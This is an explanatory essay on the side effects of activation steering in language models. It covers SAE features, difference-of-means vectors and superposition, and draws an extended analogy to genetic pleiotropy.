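# Pleiotropic features and the limits of targeted activation steering

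## What are features, activation steering and side effects?

Activation steering changes a large language model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the model's internal state while it runs. Someone who wants shorter answers could also ask for them in the prompt or retrain the model on short ones, but steering leaves both the prompt and the model's weights unchanged. It takes little compute and data, and a single number sets its strength. It is much less clear whether steering can change one behaviour without affecting others. Geneticists call a gene pleiotropic when it affects several traits, and the directions along which people steer language models may similarly affect several behaviours.

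### Directions in the residual stream

A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which works on each token separately. Both blocks read a token's vector, compute something from it and add the result back in. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries information between layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next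 token, picks one and repeats the process. Anything a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Steering works for the same reason, since a vector added to the stream partway through the stack can affect the layers that follow. This also creates a risk of side effects, because every later layer can read that vector and may use it for a different purpose.

Steering also needs the vectors to have a certain kind of structure. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations (the values in the stream), and the distance along that direction gives the concept's strength. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) collects later findings from language models, among them directions for place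 and time, and a "truth direction" along which a simple classifier can separate true statements from false ones across many topics. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the idea as a sum. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

where each w is the direction belonging to one feature. A *feature*, in this usage, is a direction that stands for some property of the input or output.

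How credible the linear representation hypothesis is depends on which version is meant. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is "not one hypothesis but a family". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a model stores features linearly from the claim that they can be read off linearly. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, distinguishes a weak version (some features are roughly directions) from a strong one (nearly all are) and judges the strong one almost certainly false for transformers. In some small networks, for instance, researchers have found onion-like axes, where moving outward leads to a different category instead of more of the same one. Steering can work even if only the weak version is true, provided that the feature being steered is roughly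 a direction.

Crowding is a further complication. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles need only be *nearly* right, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. The *superposition* hypothesis is that neural networks use this to represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this happening in a tiny network that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The network can fit more features when they are rare because rare features seldom interfere with each other. *Towards a mathematical theory of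 superposition* (2026) states the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

The cost is interference. Suppose that every w has length one, and that a later layer reads the first feature by taking a dot product with w₁. What it gets is

w₁·h = x₁ + x₂(w₁·w₂) + …

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so w₁·w₂ is about 0.31, and almost a third of one feature's strength appears in its neighbour's reading. Real models have thousands of dimensions and much smaller overlaps, but also far more neighbours. Normally, the network's non-linear steps can filter out small amounts of this noise. But a steering vector may be far larger than anything ordinary text produces, and the same steps may not filter out the noise it adds.

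Superposition would also explain why single neurons are often *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Because polysemanticity concerns what activates a neuron, it isn't enough to predict the downstream effects of steering along a direction.

### Two ways to find a direction

If neurons do not line up with features, researchers must find the directions some other way. One tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the mid-sized model of the AI company Anthropic. The encoder computes a strength for every feature i in the dictionary,

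fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ),

where eᵢ and bᵢ are learned and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum,

ĥ = b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, which people use for steering. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features. The penalty drives most of the fᵢ to zero. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active per token.

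The three SAEs reconstructed the activations imperfectly, leaving up to 35% of the variance unexplained. The dictionary is also incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them.

An SAE learns its directions without being told which concepts to look for. People label the features afterwards, mostly by reading the passages on which each one is most active, so a label describes what activates a feature, not necessarily how steering with it affects the model's output. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) give an example, which they acknowledge is hand-picked, from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One feature was active on the names of months, but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. The feature turned out to respond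 only to months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year usually comes next.

The other common recipe starts from the behaviour. One collects prompts that bring the behaviour out and matching prompts that do not, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

v = (mean of h with the behaviour) − (mean of h without it).

This is a *difference-of-means* vector. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built one for expertise from pairs of prompts that each offered two answers to the same question. In their sample pair, on superconducting qubits, the expert answer mentions the Josephson effect and the transmon regime, while the plain answer describes a computer part that uses cold temperatures and electricity. One prompt ends by choosing the expert answer, and the other ends by choosing the plain one.

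Averaging over many such pairs cancels random differences but keeps systematic ones. If the expert answers also tend to be longer, the "expert" vector will partly encode length. The procedure also doesn't give a single correct vector. Braun found that different prompt styles produced vectors that pointed in distinct directions for the same behaviour but steered about equally well.

SAE directions and difference-of-means vectors are different kinds of direction, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 23 ways of controlling a model, accordingly treats them as separate methods. An SAE direction is one entry in a dictionary trained to have few entries active at once. A difference of means may well be a blend of many such entries, in which case its side effects do not show that any single feature has those effects. Much of the evidence on side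 effects comes from difference-of-means vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), for example, used them to measure how steering one behaviour affects others in a list of 67.

Templeton and colleagues compared steering with SAE features and with difference vectors on the same seven concepts. The two methods worked about equally well for two concepts, and only the SAE feature steered usefully for the other five. But they built each difference vector from just one or two positive and negative examples, and they say that such vectors may do as well or better with more data.

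### Adding, clamping and ablating

The basic steering rule is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Steering replaces h, the activation at the chosen layer, with h′ = h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the *steering strength*. The model then computes the remaining layers from h′ as usual. Researchers usually add the vector at every token, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. Strengths are hard to compare between papers because researchers scale v differently. Ong and colleagues, for example, multiply by an extra factor that evens out magnitudes between layers.

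*Clamping* fixes a feature at a chosen value instead of adding a constant to it. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error left over, set one feature's strength to a value c, and kept the other features and the error as they were. Since the decoder is a weighted sum, only one term moves, and the result is

h′ = h + (c − fᵢ(h))dᵢ.

This is the same steering rule, except that the strength varies by token. It is large where the feature was absent and small where the feature's activation was already close to c.

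*Ablating* a direction v removes the part of h that lies along it. If v has length one, that part is (v·h)v, so ablation gives h′ = h − (v·h)v. Clamping an SAE feature to zero removes only what the encoder attributed to that feature, whereas ablation also removes whatever neighbouring features contributed along v.

In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was most active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they clamped the feature to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping a transport infrastructure feature to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

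These striking results are good evidence that the features do something close to what their labels suggest. They are not measurements of side effects, and Templeton and colleagues did not present them as such. To get an interesting result, they typically had to push a feature *outside* the range it reaches on ordinary text. They suspect this is because a feature normally activates together with related ones, while steering changes it alone. At around a hundred times the maximum of that range, the model usually broke down, for instance by repeating one token indefinitely. There is therefore a range of steering strengths between no visible effect and collapse, and a few transcripts cannot show what else changes within it.

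### What counts as a side effect

If steering makes a model describe itself as a bridge, whether the steering succeeded depends on what the person doing it wanted. The *intended behaviour* is the one that person wants to change. A *side effect* is a change that steering causes in any other behaviour or ability, even if the change is welcome. *Specificity* is how much the intended behaviour changes relative to everything else.

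An everyday request for short answers can have the side effect of making a language model's replies seem less expert. Cho and colleagues told three models to be concise and had one of them, Qwen3-8B, compare each reply with one written without the instruction. Qwen3-8B picked the concise reply as the more expert of the two only 25.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This side effect came from a prompt, not from activation steering.

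Steering has a similar effect. Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, a newer small model from Google, with a vector for minimal answers. Across the whole range of strengths, from pushing against minimal answers to pushing for them, the model's tendency to give examples fell by 0.92 points on a four-point scale and its initiative fell by 0.90. Cho and colleagues found the reverse effect. They prompted a Llama 3 model to be concise, then added their "expert" vector to restore the expertise it had lost. The share of comparisons the model won on expertise rose from 28% to 66%, but its share on concision fell from 81% to 37%.

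A short answer has less room to sound expert, so the loss of apparent expertise may be part of the request. It still counts as a side effect under the definition above, whether steering causes it by shortening the answer or separately. Geneticists also draw this distinction for pleiotropy.

Steering cannot leave literally everything else unchanged. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) observes that a vector that makes some sentences more probable must make others less probable. It is more sensible to require that other measurable behaviours stay the same, but that requirement is only as strict as the measurement. The smallest effect that Ong and colleagues could detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points on their scale, so a smaller change would have counted as no change.

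Reducing the steering strength is an obvious but limited remedy for side effects. Yang and colleagues find that wanted and unwanted effects generally grow together as strength increases. If both grow in proportion to the strength α, which Ong and colleagues found to be roughly true within the range they used, then lowering α shrinks both by the same factor and leaves specificity unchanged. Suppose a useful change is one point and a detectable one is a tenth of a point. Then a strength that produces a useful change without detectable side effects exists only if every other behaviour moves less than a tenth as much as the intended one.

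Targeted steering needs a strength α at which the intended behaviour changes usefully and no other behaviour changes detectably. Let Δᵢ(α) be the change in the intended behaviour i at strength α, and Δⱼ(α) the change in any other behaviour j. If u is the smallest useful change and ε the smallest detectable one, then α must satisfy Δᵢ(α) ≥ u and |Δⱼ(α)| < ε for every other behaviour j.

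## What is pleiotropy, and does the idea fit learned features?

Pleiotropy is the effect of one gene, or one mutation, on several traits. For example, the mutations that cause cystic fibrosis, mainly a lung disease, also make men infertile. The German geneticist Ludwig Plate coined the term in 1910, but Gregor Mendel had already described a case in the 1866 paper that founded genetics. His pea plants with brown seed coats also had violet flowers and spots at the leaf joints, while those with white seed coats had white flowers and no spots. He thought one hereditary factor controlled all three traits.

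A steering vector that makes answers both shorter and less expert looks like a similar case. How similar it is depends on how the extra effect arises, and geneticists distinguish three possibilities.

### Direct, mediated and spurious pleiotropy

In *direct* (or horizontal) pleiotropy, a gene affects two traits by separate routes. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, gives the example of CRYAB, a gene with apparently unrelated functions in the eye and the heart. Mutations that cut its protein short are associated with cataracts and with a disease of the heart muscle, neither of which causes the other.

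In *mediated* (or vertical) pleiotropy, one trait changes because another did. The sickle cell mutation, for example, makes haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, clump together after it releases its oxygen. The clumps bend red blood cells into sickle shapes, and because the bent cells flow badly through narrow vessels, organs get too little blood.

Mediation has a testable consequence. If LDL cholesterol causes coronary artery disease, then *any* variant that raises LDL should also raise the risk of disease, whichever gene it affects. (A variant is a place in the genome where people's DNA differs, often by a single letter.) *HOPS*, which introduces a score for direct pleiotropy, treats this pattern as the sign of mediated pleiotropy. Under mediation, a change in the environment that alters the first trait will also alter the second, as Paaby and Rockman (2013) note in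 *The many faces of pleiotropy*.

The same reasoning applies to steering. If brevity itself makes answers seem less expert, then anything that shortens them should have that effect, and Cho and colleagues' prompt for concision did. This fits mediation but doesn't establish it, because a request for concision may activate the same features as a steering vector for brevity. Answers shortened by hand would be a better test.

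Both routes can operate at once. Suppose that a variant changes the first trait by g, that each unit of change in the first trait changes the other by b, and that the variant also changes the other trait directly by d. The total change in the other trait is then

T = d + bg

Pure mediation means d = 0, and purely direct pleiotropy means b = 0. If g is 2 and T is 1, the data fit b = 0.5 with no direct effect, d = 1 with no mediation, or anything in between. For this reason, Hemani, Bowden and Davey Smith (2018) conclude in *Evaluating the potential role of pleiotropy in Mendelian randomization studies* that summary data on one variant and two traits can never prove mediation. Data on several variants help, because under pure mediation T is the same multiple of g for every variant. MR-Egger, a statistical test from genetics, builds on this idea. However, the ratio of T to g can also be constant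 without this mediation if all the variants act through a third trait that influences both of the others.

*Spurious* pleiotropy occurs when an effect on a trait is attributed to the wrong variant. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so variants that are close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, a correlation geneticists call *linkage disequilibrium*. Suppose one variant affects height, a neighbouring variant affects the risk of asthma, and almost everyone who has one also has the other. A study that tracks only the height variant will find it associated with asthma as well. *PolarMorphism enables discovery of shared genetic variants across multiple traits* describes a related case in which the tracked variant is only a marker, linked to one variant that affects the first trait and another that affects the second.

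Researchers define pleiotropy and its types differently. Hans Grüneberg, who studied a skeletal abnormality in rats in the 1930s, called pleiotropy "spurious" when a single gene product has several uses or sets off a chain of events. Some later authors use the word for mediated pleiotropy, and Hemani and colleagues note that part of the literature doesn't count mediation as pleiotropy at all. A claim that pleiotropy is common or rare may therefore depend on which cases its author includes.

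### How many traits does a variant affect?

A *genome-wide association study* measures a trait in many people and tests variants across the genome for association with it. A *phenome-wide scan* tests one variant against as much of the phenome, the full set of an organism's traits, as possible. Geneticists have pooled 4,155 public genome-wide studies and closely examined 558 traits with strong enough data. The regions associated with these traits cover more than half of the genome, and 90% of those regions overlap regions associated with other traits.

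The 90% figure is for regions, and a region contains many variants. Two traits can map to the same region because one variant affects both or because two neighbouring variants affect one each. Zhang calls such an overlap *statistical* pleiotropy, which may or may not be biological. The figure also doesn't separate direct effects from mediated ones. In an analysis of 61 traits and diseases from the UK Biobank, a large British health database, less than 13% of the significant effects were direct. The others were mediated by another trait or due to a confounder.

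Experiments that disable one gene at a time avoid the linkage problem, because the experimenter knows which gene has changed, and they seem to find less pleiotropy. Paaby and Rockman review a yeast experiment that covered 4,718 gene deletions and 254 features of cell shape. Just over a third of the deletions affected two or more features. In another experiment, which measured growth in 21 environments, only 5% of the deletions had an effect in three or more. Pooled data of this kind tend to give an L-shaped distribution, in which many genes affect few traits and a few genes affect many.

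Much of that shape depends on how researchers count. The yeast studies left out 1,105 deletions that killed the cell. A dead cell differs from a living one in every trait, so including those deletions turns the L into a U. The growth study also counted only differences between environments, so a mutant that grew slowly everywhere scored zero. Two groups analysed the same data on 45 possible defects in worm embryos. One found an average of 4.6 defects per gene and called pleiotropy low, while the other found an average of seven and called it extensive.

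Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An Expanded View of Complex Traits*, give a reason to expect effects nearly everywhere, using height as their main example. The 697 regions with statistically significant links to height explain 16% of its variation, but common variants together account for 86% of its expected heritability. They estimate that more than 100,000 variants affect height independently. The typical variant is associated with a height difference of 0.14 mm, about a tenth of the typical difference for the significant variants.

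Their explanation is the *omnigenic model*, in which a modest number of *core* genes affect a trait directly and every other gene active in the relevant tissue is *peripheral*. The network that regulates genes in a cell is so densely connected that any active gene is only a few steps from a core gene, so a variant that alters a peripheral gene will also slightly affect the core genes. Peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more, so their tiny effects can together matter more than those of the core genes.

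The model implies widespread pleiotropy. If two diseases depend on the same tissue, a variant that changes gene regulation there should have at least a weak effect on both, even if neither disease causes the other. Boyle and colleagues call this *network pleiotropy*. When the two diseases have different core genes, they may share many variants whose effects on one disease have little correlation with their effects on the other.

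Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, turned the idea into a formal model that separates the direct contributions of core genes from the indirect contributions of peripheral genes. The two kinds of gene are hard to tell apart. A reviewer of *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* asked whether a gene whose protein directly regulates a core gene should count as core or peripheral. Boyle and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction might be a matter of degree, and that some diseases might have no core genes.

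Biologists disagree about whether most genes affect most traits. One argument for the strongest version of the claim that they do is that all genes in a cell compete for the same raw materials and machinery, so a change to one must slightly affect the rest. Paaby and Rockman observe that this can be true but inconsequential. Opponents argue that mutations mostly affect traits within one functional group, and they cite the L-shaped distributions. But weak effects are easy to miss, and a reanalysis showed that the statistical method behind some of those distributions would find restricted pleiotropy even in data simulated with pervasive pleiotropy. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* describes the disagreement as being about whether small effects matter, which seems right. It is plausible that most genes affect most traits if any non-zero effect counts, but there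 is much less evidence that most genes have large effects on most traits.

By default, we should expect that steering a feature will probably have some effect on almost everything. In 1930 the statistician R. A. Fisher pictured a mutation as a step in a space with one dimension for every trait. A random step is almost never exactly parallel to one axis, so it changes every trait a little. Zhang calls this a toy model that nobody should expect to match biology. It fits steering more literally, because a steering vector is a step in a space with many dimensions, and superposition crowds that space with other features' directions. The model leaves open how large the biggest side effects are.

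### From genes to features

The table sets out the correspondence.

| In genetics | In steering | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Feature, moved by a chosen amount | People are born with their variants, while experimenters set features |
| Trait | Behaviour | A behaviour depends more on how someone defines and scores it |
| Neighbouring variants inherited together | Features that are active together, or whose directions overlap | Steering separates features that are active together, but not directions that overlap |
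| Phenome-wide scan | Scoring many behaviours while steering one feature | The genetic scan finds associations, while steering finds effects |
| Gene knockout | Ablating a feature | An organism develops without the gene, while the model trained with the feature intact |

Ong and colleagues measured 67 behaviours. Their study is the closest work here to a phenome-wide scan, but it tested difference-of-means vectors rather than single features.

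Joint inheritance has two counterparts in language models. The first is that some features are often active in the same text, as a feature for French and one for accented letters would be. Someone who only observed the model might credit the French feature with effects caused by the accent feature. Steering the French feature alone avoids this error, for the same reason that geneticists prefer making a mutation to observing one. The second is that a difference-of-means vector can combine several features, so steering with it can reintroduce the error. For example, an "expert" vector built from long answers may lengthen the model's answers even if the expertise feature has no such effect.

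Overlapping directions are harder to deal with. In the five-feature pentagon, the directions of neighbouring features have a dot product of 0.31, so adding 10 units along one feature's direction raises its neighbour's reading by 3.1. If the neighbour controls politeness, the model may become more polite. This is a real side effect of the vector, but attributing it to the first feature would be the same mistake as attributing asthma to the height variant.

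Plant and animal breeders care about this distinction because it affects what they can fix. Breeding can eventually separate linked variants, but when a single variant causes both traits, the connection is supposed to be permanent. Paaby and Rockman warn that neither rule is reliable, since some linked variants almost never separate and other genes can modify a pleiotropic effect. Steering has a similar complication. Subtracting the part of the vector that lies along the politeness direction removes the overlap with that direction. But when there are more features than dimensions, the other features' directions usually span the whole space, and only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so the overlap can be shifted or reduced but not entirely removed.

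### Clean inputs, many outputs

Pleiotropy concerns a unit's outputs, while polysemanticity, which is easily confused with it, concerns the unit's inputs. A feature can have one without the other.

Steering with a feature that is active only on formal letters, and accurately labeled as such, might still add salutations, lengthen sentences, and remove contractions and jokes. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a similar real case, since clamping it changed what the model said about its own identity.

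A gene can affect several traits whether its product does one thing or many. Zhang describes HIS7, a yeast gene whose protein has a single catalytic activity. The cell uses that activity to make both histidine, a building block of proteins, and purines, which go into DNA. Serum albumin, in contrast, is pleiotropic because it has several molecular functions: it binds fatty acids and toxic substances and also helps oxidize nitric oxide. As with HIS7, later layers may use a feature with a single clean meaning for several purposes.

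The reverse case is possible too. A neuron might respond to both poems and recipes and do nothing except make a line break more likely. It would look polysemantic and would hardly be pleiotropic. (On closer inspection, it might turn out to have been responding to short lines all along.)

This matters for sparse autoencoders because people often value them for their clean features, but neither term of the standard training objective measures a feature's effect on the model's output. A cleaner dictionary may have more specific effects, but this has to be measured directly and can't be inferred from a tidy set of activating examples.

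### Where the analogy fails

The most favourable difference is that experimenters can set features at will. Geneticists who study people must work with the variants that people happen to carry, and many of their statistical methods exist to compensate for experiments they cannot run. Someone steering a model can run the same prompt repeatedly with and without the vector, changing nothing else. Any consistent difference in the output is then an effect of the vector, although it remains uncertain how the vector produced that effect and whether it matches the intended feature.

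The comparison between genes and features is weaker for dose. A person usually carries zero, one or two copies of a variant, but a steering strength can be any number, including one that takes the feature far outside its normal range. The number of behaviours a feature affects therefore depends on the strength. Suppose that steering changes four behaviours by 0.2, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.005 points per unit of strength, and that the smallest detectable change is 0.1 points. The feature appears to affect one behaviour at a strength of 1 and three at a strength of 6. The ratios between the four effects are the same at both strengths, so they describe the feature better than the count does. At strengths high enough to make a model repeat one token forever, every behaviour changes, much as every trait of a yeast cell changes when the cell dies.

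Another difference is that an analyst makes a dictionary of features, whereas the genome exists whether or not anyone studies it. One feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and each of these may appear less pleiotropic than the original. Zhang points out a similar problem in genetics, where finer mapping lowers the statistical pleiotropy of a region because each region then contains fewer linked variants. But geneticists can't subdivide DNA beyond a single letter. Nobody has found a comparable limit for features, so a feature's pleiotropy has to be reported together with the dictionary the feature came from.

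Behaviours have no natural boundaries either. Genetics has the same problem with traits and doesn't offer much of a solution. Zhang asks whether the height of a tree and twice its height are two traits. They clearly aren't, but the lengths of a person's left and right arms are a harder case, and those of an arm and a leg are harder still. In practice, researchers usually count every trait they measured unless two are perfectly correlated. Likewise, "gives examples", "explains its reasoning" and "writes long answers" could be three model behaviours or three ways of scoring one. Measuring length separately in words, sentences and paragraphs can triple the number of side effects counted without any change to the model.

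The choice of list can also bias the result. Zhang notes that researchers tend to check a mutation that causes heart disease for other effects on the heart. Similarly, someone who steers a model to be more honest will probably test for bluntness and hedging but may not think to test arithmetic. Paaby and Rockman give the example of 661 worm genes, each of which affected only some of 44 early-embryo traits when researchers suppressed it. None of the embryos survived, so if the list had included adult traits, every gene would have affected all of them.

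## Why does steering one feature change several behaviours?

There is a simple mathematical reason to expect steering to change most of the behaviours on any list at least slightly. That reason alone does not explain the large side effects, which have at least five possible causes.

### The local linear account

Let φⱼ(h) be any quantity that the model computes after the steered layer, such as the strength of a later feature or the score of a possible next word, written as a function of the activation h. The *gradient* of φⱼ is the vector ∇φⱼ(h), which gives the rate at which φⱼ changes with each coordinate of h. Steering replaces h with h + αv. Over a short enough step φⱼ is close to a straight line, so

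Δⱼ = φⱼ(h + αv) − φⱼ(h) ≈ α ∇φⱼ(h)·v

To first order, the change in a quantity j is the steering strength times the dot product of j's gradient with the steering vector v. At this order, steering leaves j unchanged only if the gradient is exactly perpendicular to v. Of thousands of quantities, hardly any will meet this condition, and the changes in the others are side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) gives the same expansion for SAE features but uses it only to motivate experiments.

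The formula also explains why side effects need not be mutual. The effect of steering A on B depends on A's vector and B's gradient, while the reverse effect depends on B's vector and A's gradient, so the two products can have opposite signs. Ong and colleagues found opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the behaviour pairs with significant effects in both directions.

Suppose a residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and a later component, which we'll call a *reader*, takes the dot product of the stream with its own unit vector r. The gradient of this reading is r, so adding αv to the stream changes the reading by α(r·v). The squared overlaps of v with 4,096 perpendicular axes add up to one, so their average is 1/4,096. A random reader therefore typically overlaps with v by about 1/64. At a strength of 8, the reading changes by 4 for an intended reader with an overlap of 0.5, and typically by 0.125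 for an unrelated reader.

One such change is negligible, but there may be many readers. With 10,000 unrelated readers, the square root of the sum of the squared changes is 0.125 × √10,000 = 12.5, about three times the intended change. Lowering the steering strength would leave that ratio unchanged.

The total of 12.5 overstates the problem, because about half of the unrelated readers move up and half move down, and even the most affected of the 10,000 probably moves by only about 0.5. When Ong and colleagues steered along random directions, their judged scores changed by about 0.007 points on the four-point scale. The median significant side effect of their real steering vectors was 0.20 to 0.25 points, around 30 times as large. Accidental overlap therefore seems to explain very little of what they measured. To explain the larger side effects, we need a reason why a behaviour's gradient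 lines up with the steering vector much better than chance, or why the linear account fails.

### Do thresholds absorb small pushes?

Thresholds in the network may absorb small pushes from steering. Suppose a neuron gives no output until its reading passes 0.3. If the reading was 0 before steering, a push of 0.125 leaves the output at zero, and the side effect stops there. If the reading was 0.25, the same push takes it over the threshold. If the neuron was already active, the push passes through in full. Tripling the steering strength to 24 raises the typical push to 0.375, which is enough to activate even a neuron whose reading was 0.

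Trained models do behave somewhat like this. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of activation space where small changes barely affect the output, separated by boundaries where they affect it a lot. Randomly initialised models don't have these regions, and the boundaries sharpen with training.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether this protection distinguishes real features from noise. They rotated an activation in an early layer towards a chosen direction until the activation near the end of the model had moved by a set amount. Then they repeated this with mixtures of two directions. Let x and y be the parts of the push along each direction, both measured in units of the push that would be enough along that direction alone. They fitted the boundary as

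xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, only the overall size of the push matters. If p is larger, a push that mixes directions must be bigger than a push along one direction to have the same effect, as expected if the network filters out interference. The median p was 2.30 for difference-of-means directions, 2.19 for SAE features and 2.02 for random directions.

That is evidence of filtering, but the filtering is weak. The formula implies that an even mixture of two directions must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure push, which is only 5% larger when p is 2.3. For 100 perpendicular directions, it must be about 35% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent is higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network whose features they knew exactly, p was between 3 and 3.4. They also acknowledge that the flat regions could come from some general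 robustness instead of error correction.

Thresholds can be consistent with Ong and colleagues' finding that side effects grow almost in proportion to steering strength. For a single prompt, a threshold should produce a flat stretch followed by a rise, but each of their estimates averages over as many as 96 prompts. If the threshold comes at a different strength for each prompt, the average can be close to a straight line.

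### Overlapping directions

The first of the five causes is overlap between the steering vector and another feature's direction, which resembles *spurious* pleiotropy.

Researchers can test whether a steering vector's effect depends on its overlap with other directions by removing those directions from the vector and steering again. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) applies this test to vectors that change models' self-reported attitude to risk and vectors that change the risks they take. After the self-report directions were removed from the behaviour vectors, those built from task instructions kept 97% of their effect on behaviour and those built from the model's own choices kept 92%, so the effect evidently did not depend much on the overlap.

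The self-report vectors overlapped with one another much more. Two kinds kept 72% and 76% of their effect, on average, when the researchers removed the other kinds one at a time. Removing the combined span of the other self-report directions largely eliminated the effect, while removing the same number of random directions left 99% of it. Checking directions in pairs can miss this overlap. For example, a unit vector with four equal components overlaps with each of its four axes by 0.5. Removing one axis leaves 87% of the vector's length, but removing all four leaves nothing.

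### Several circuits reading one feature

Side effects can also arise when the vector matches one feature perfectly, because several later circuits may use that feature for different purposes. This is *direct* pleiotropy, as with the yeast gene HIS7.

A model's weights show which circuits could use a feature. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe each SAE feature by its encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and its decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. They multiply these vectors by four of the model's matrices, without running any text. Multiplying the encoder vector by the input embeddings shows which tokens activate the feature, and multiplying the decoder vector by the output matrix shows which next tokens it promotes. The other two are the query and key matrices of an attention head in the next layer. They give each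 token a *query* and a *key*, and a token attends most to tokens whose keys match its query. Multiplying the decoder vector by these matrices shows how the feature changes what a token attends to and how much attention it receives.

Liu and Deng called a feature semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in embedding and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. For example, one feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". Judged by the tokens they promote, an average of 24% of features per layer were semantic in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, so the remaining features aren't necessarily meaningless.

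The ablation results are more informative. Removing a semantic feature changed its top token's score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a non-semantic feature active at the same position. Liu and Deng also removed features whose weights suggested a specialised role in an attention head. For queries, the median effect on that head's attention was 43 to 2,161 times that of removing a matched feature. For keys, it was 9 to 37 times.

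The same decoder vector is therefore multiplied by the output matrix and by the query and key matrices of every head in the next layer, and each gives a separate dot product. One feature can both affect the output directly and take part in attention. In the Gemma models, semantic features tended to take part less in attention, but the two distributions overlapped substantially. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, features that recognise input tokens could take part more than other features. However, Liu and Deng did not count how many circuits use each feature, and their attention analysis stops at the next layer.

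### One function, many outputs

The gradient in the linear account depends on h, so the same feature can have different effects in different prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much these effects vary in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They used three SAEs, each with about 65,000 features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each selected feature, they took up to 64 prompts on which it was active, removed it, and recorded the change in the *logits*, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. They measured this change relative to the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, so the SAE's own errors did not count as effects of the feature. If a feature had one fixed effect, its logit changes would all point in the same direction and differ only in size.

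The researchers compared features for concepts with features for functions. The concept features came from a task in which the model names the country a city is in. The function features were active on at least 90% of the examples in tasks such as repeating the word that had followed an earlier pattern or completing rules about invented words. Removing nine of the function features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task that attaches arbitrary labels to trigger words, while removing nine comparable features left it at 93.6% on average.

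Only 25 of the 10,632 concept features with enough data had a fixed effect, as did 3 of the 239 function features (counting a feature once for each task and SAE that yielded it). Concept features more often had effects with some low-dimensional structure, usually spanning several directions. Between 14% and 36% of them did, depending on the SAE. Among the remaining function features, 3 had effects confined to a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of the patterns that Hoang and colleagues tested for. The claim that function features have mostly diffuse effects therefore applies only to the third that could be classified.

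These results make side effects harder to count. A feature for copying should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. It is extremely pleiotropic if we count the tokens it affects, but copying may be the only behaviour it changes. The concept features are more worrying for targeted steering. Hoang and colleagues suggest that suppressing a feature for France could raise the scores of other countries or of other languages, depending on the prompt's wording. They removed features at natural strengths, in one layer of one small model, so adding a feature at high strength could have different effects.

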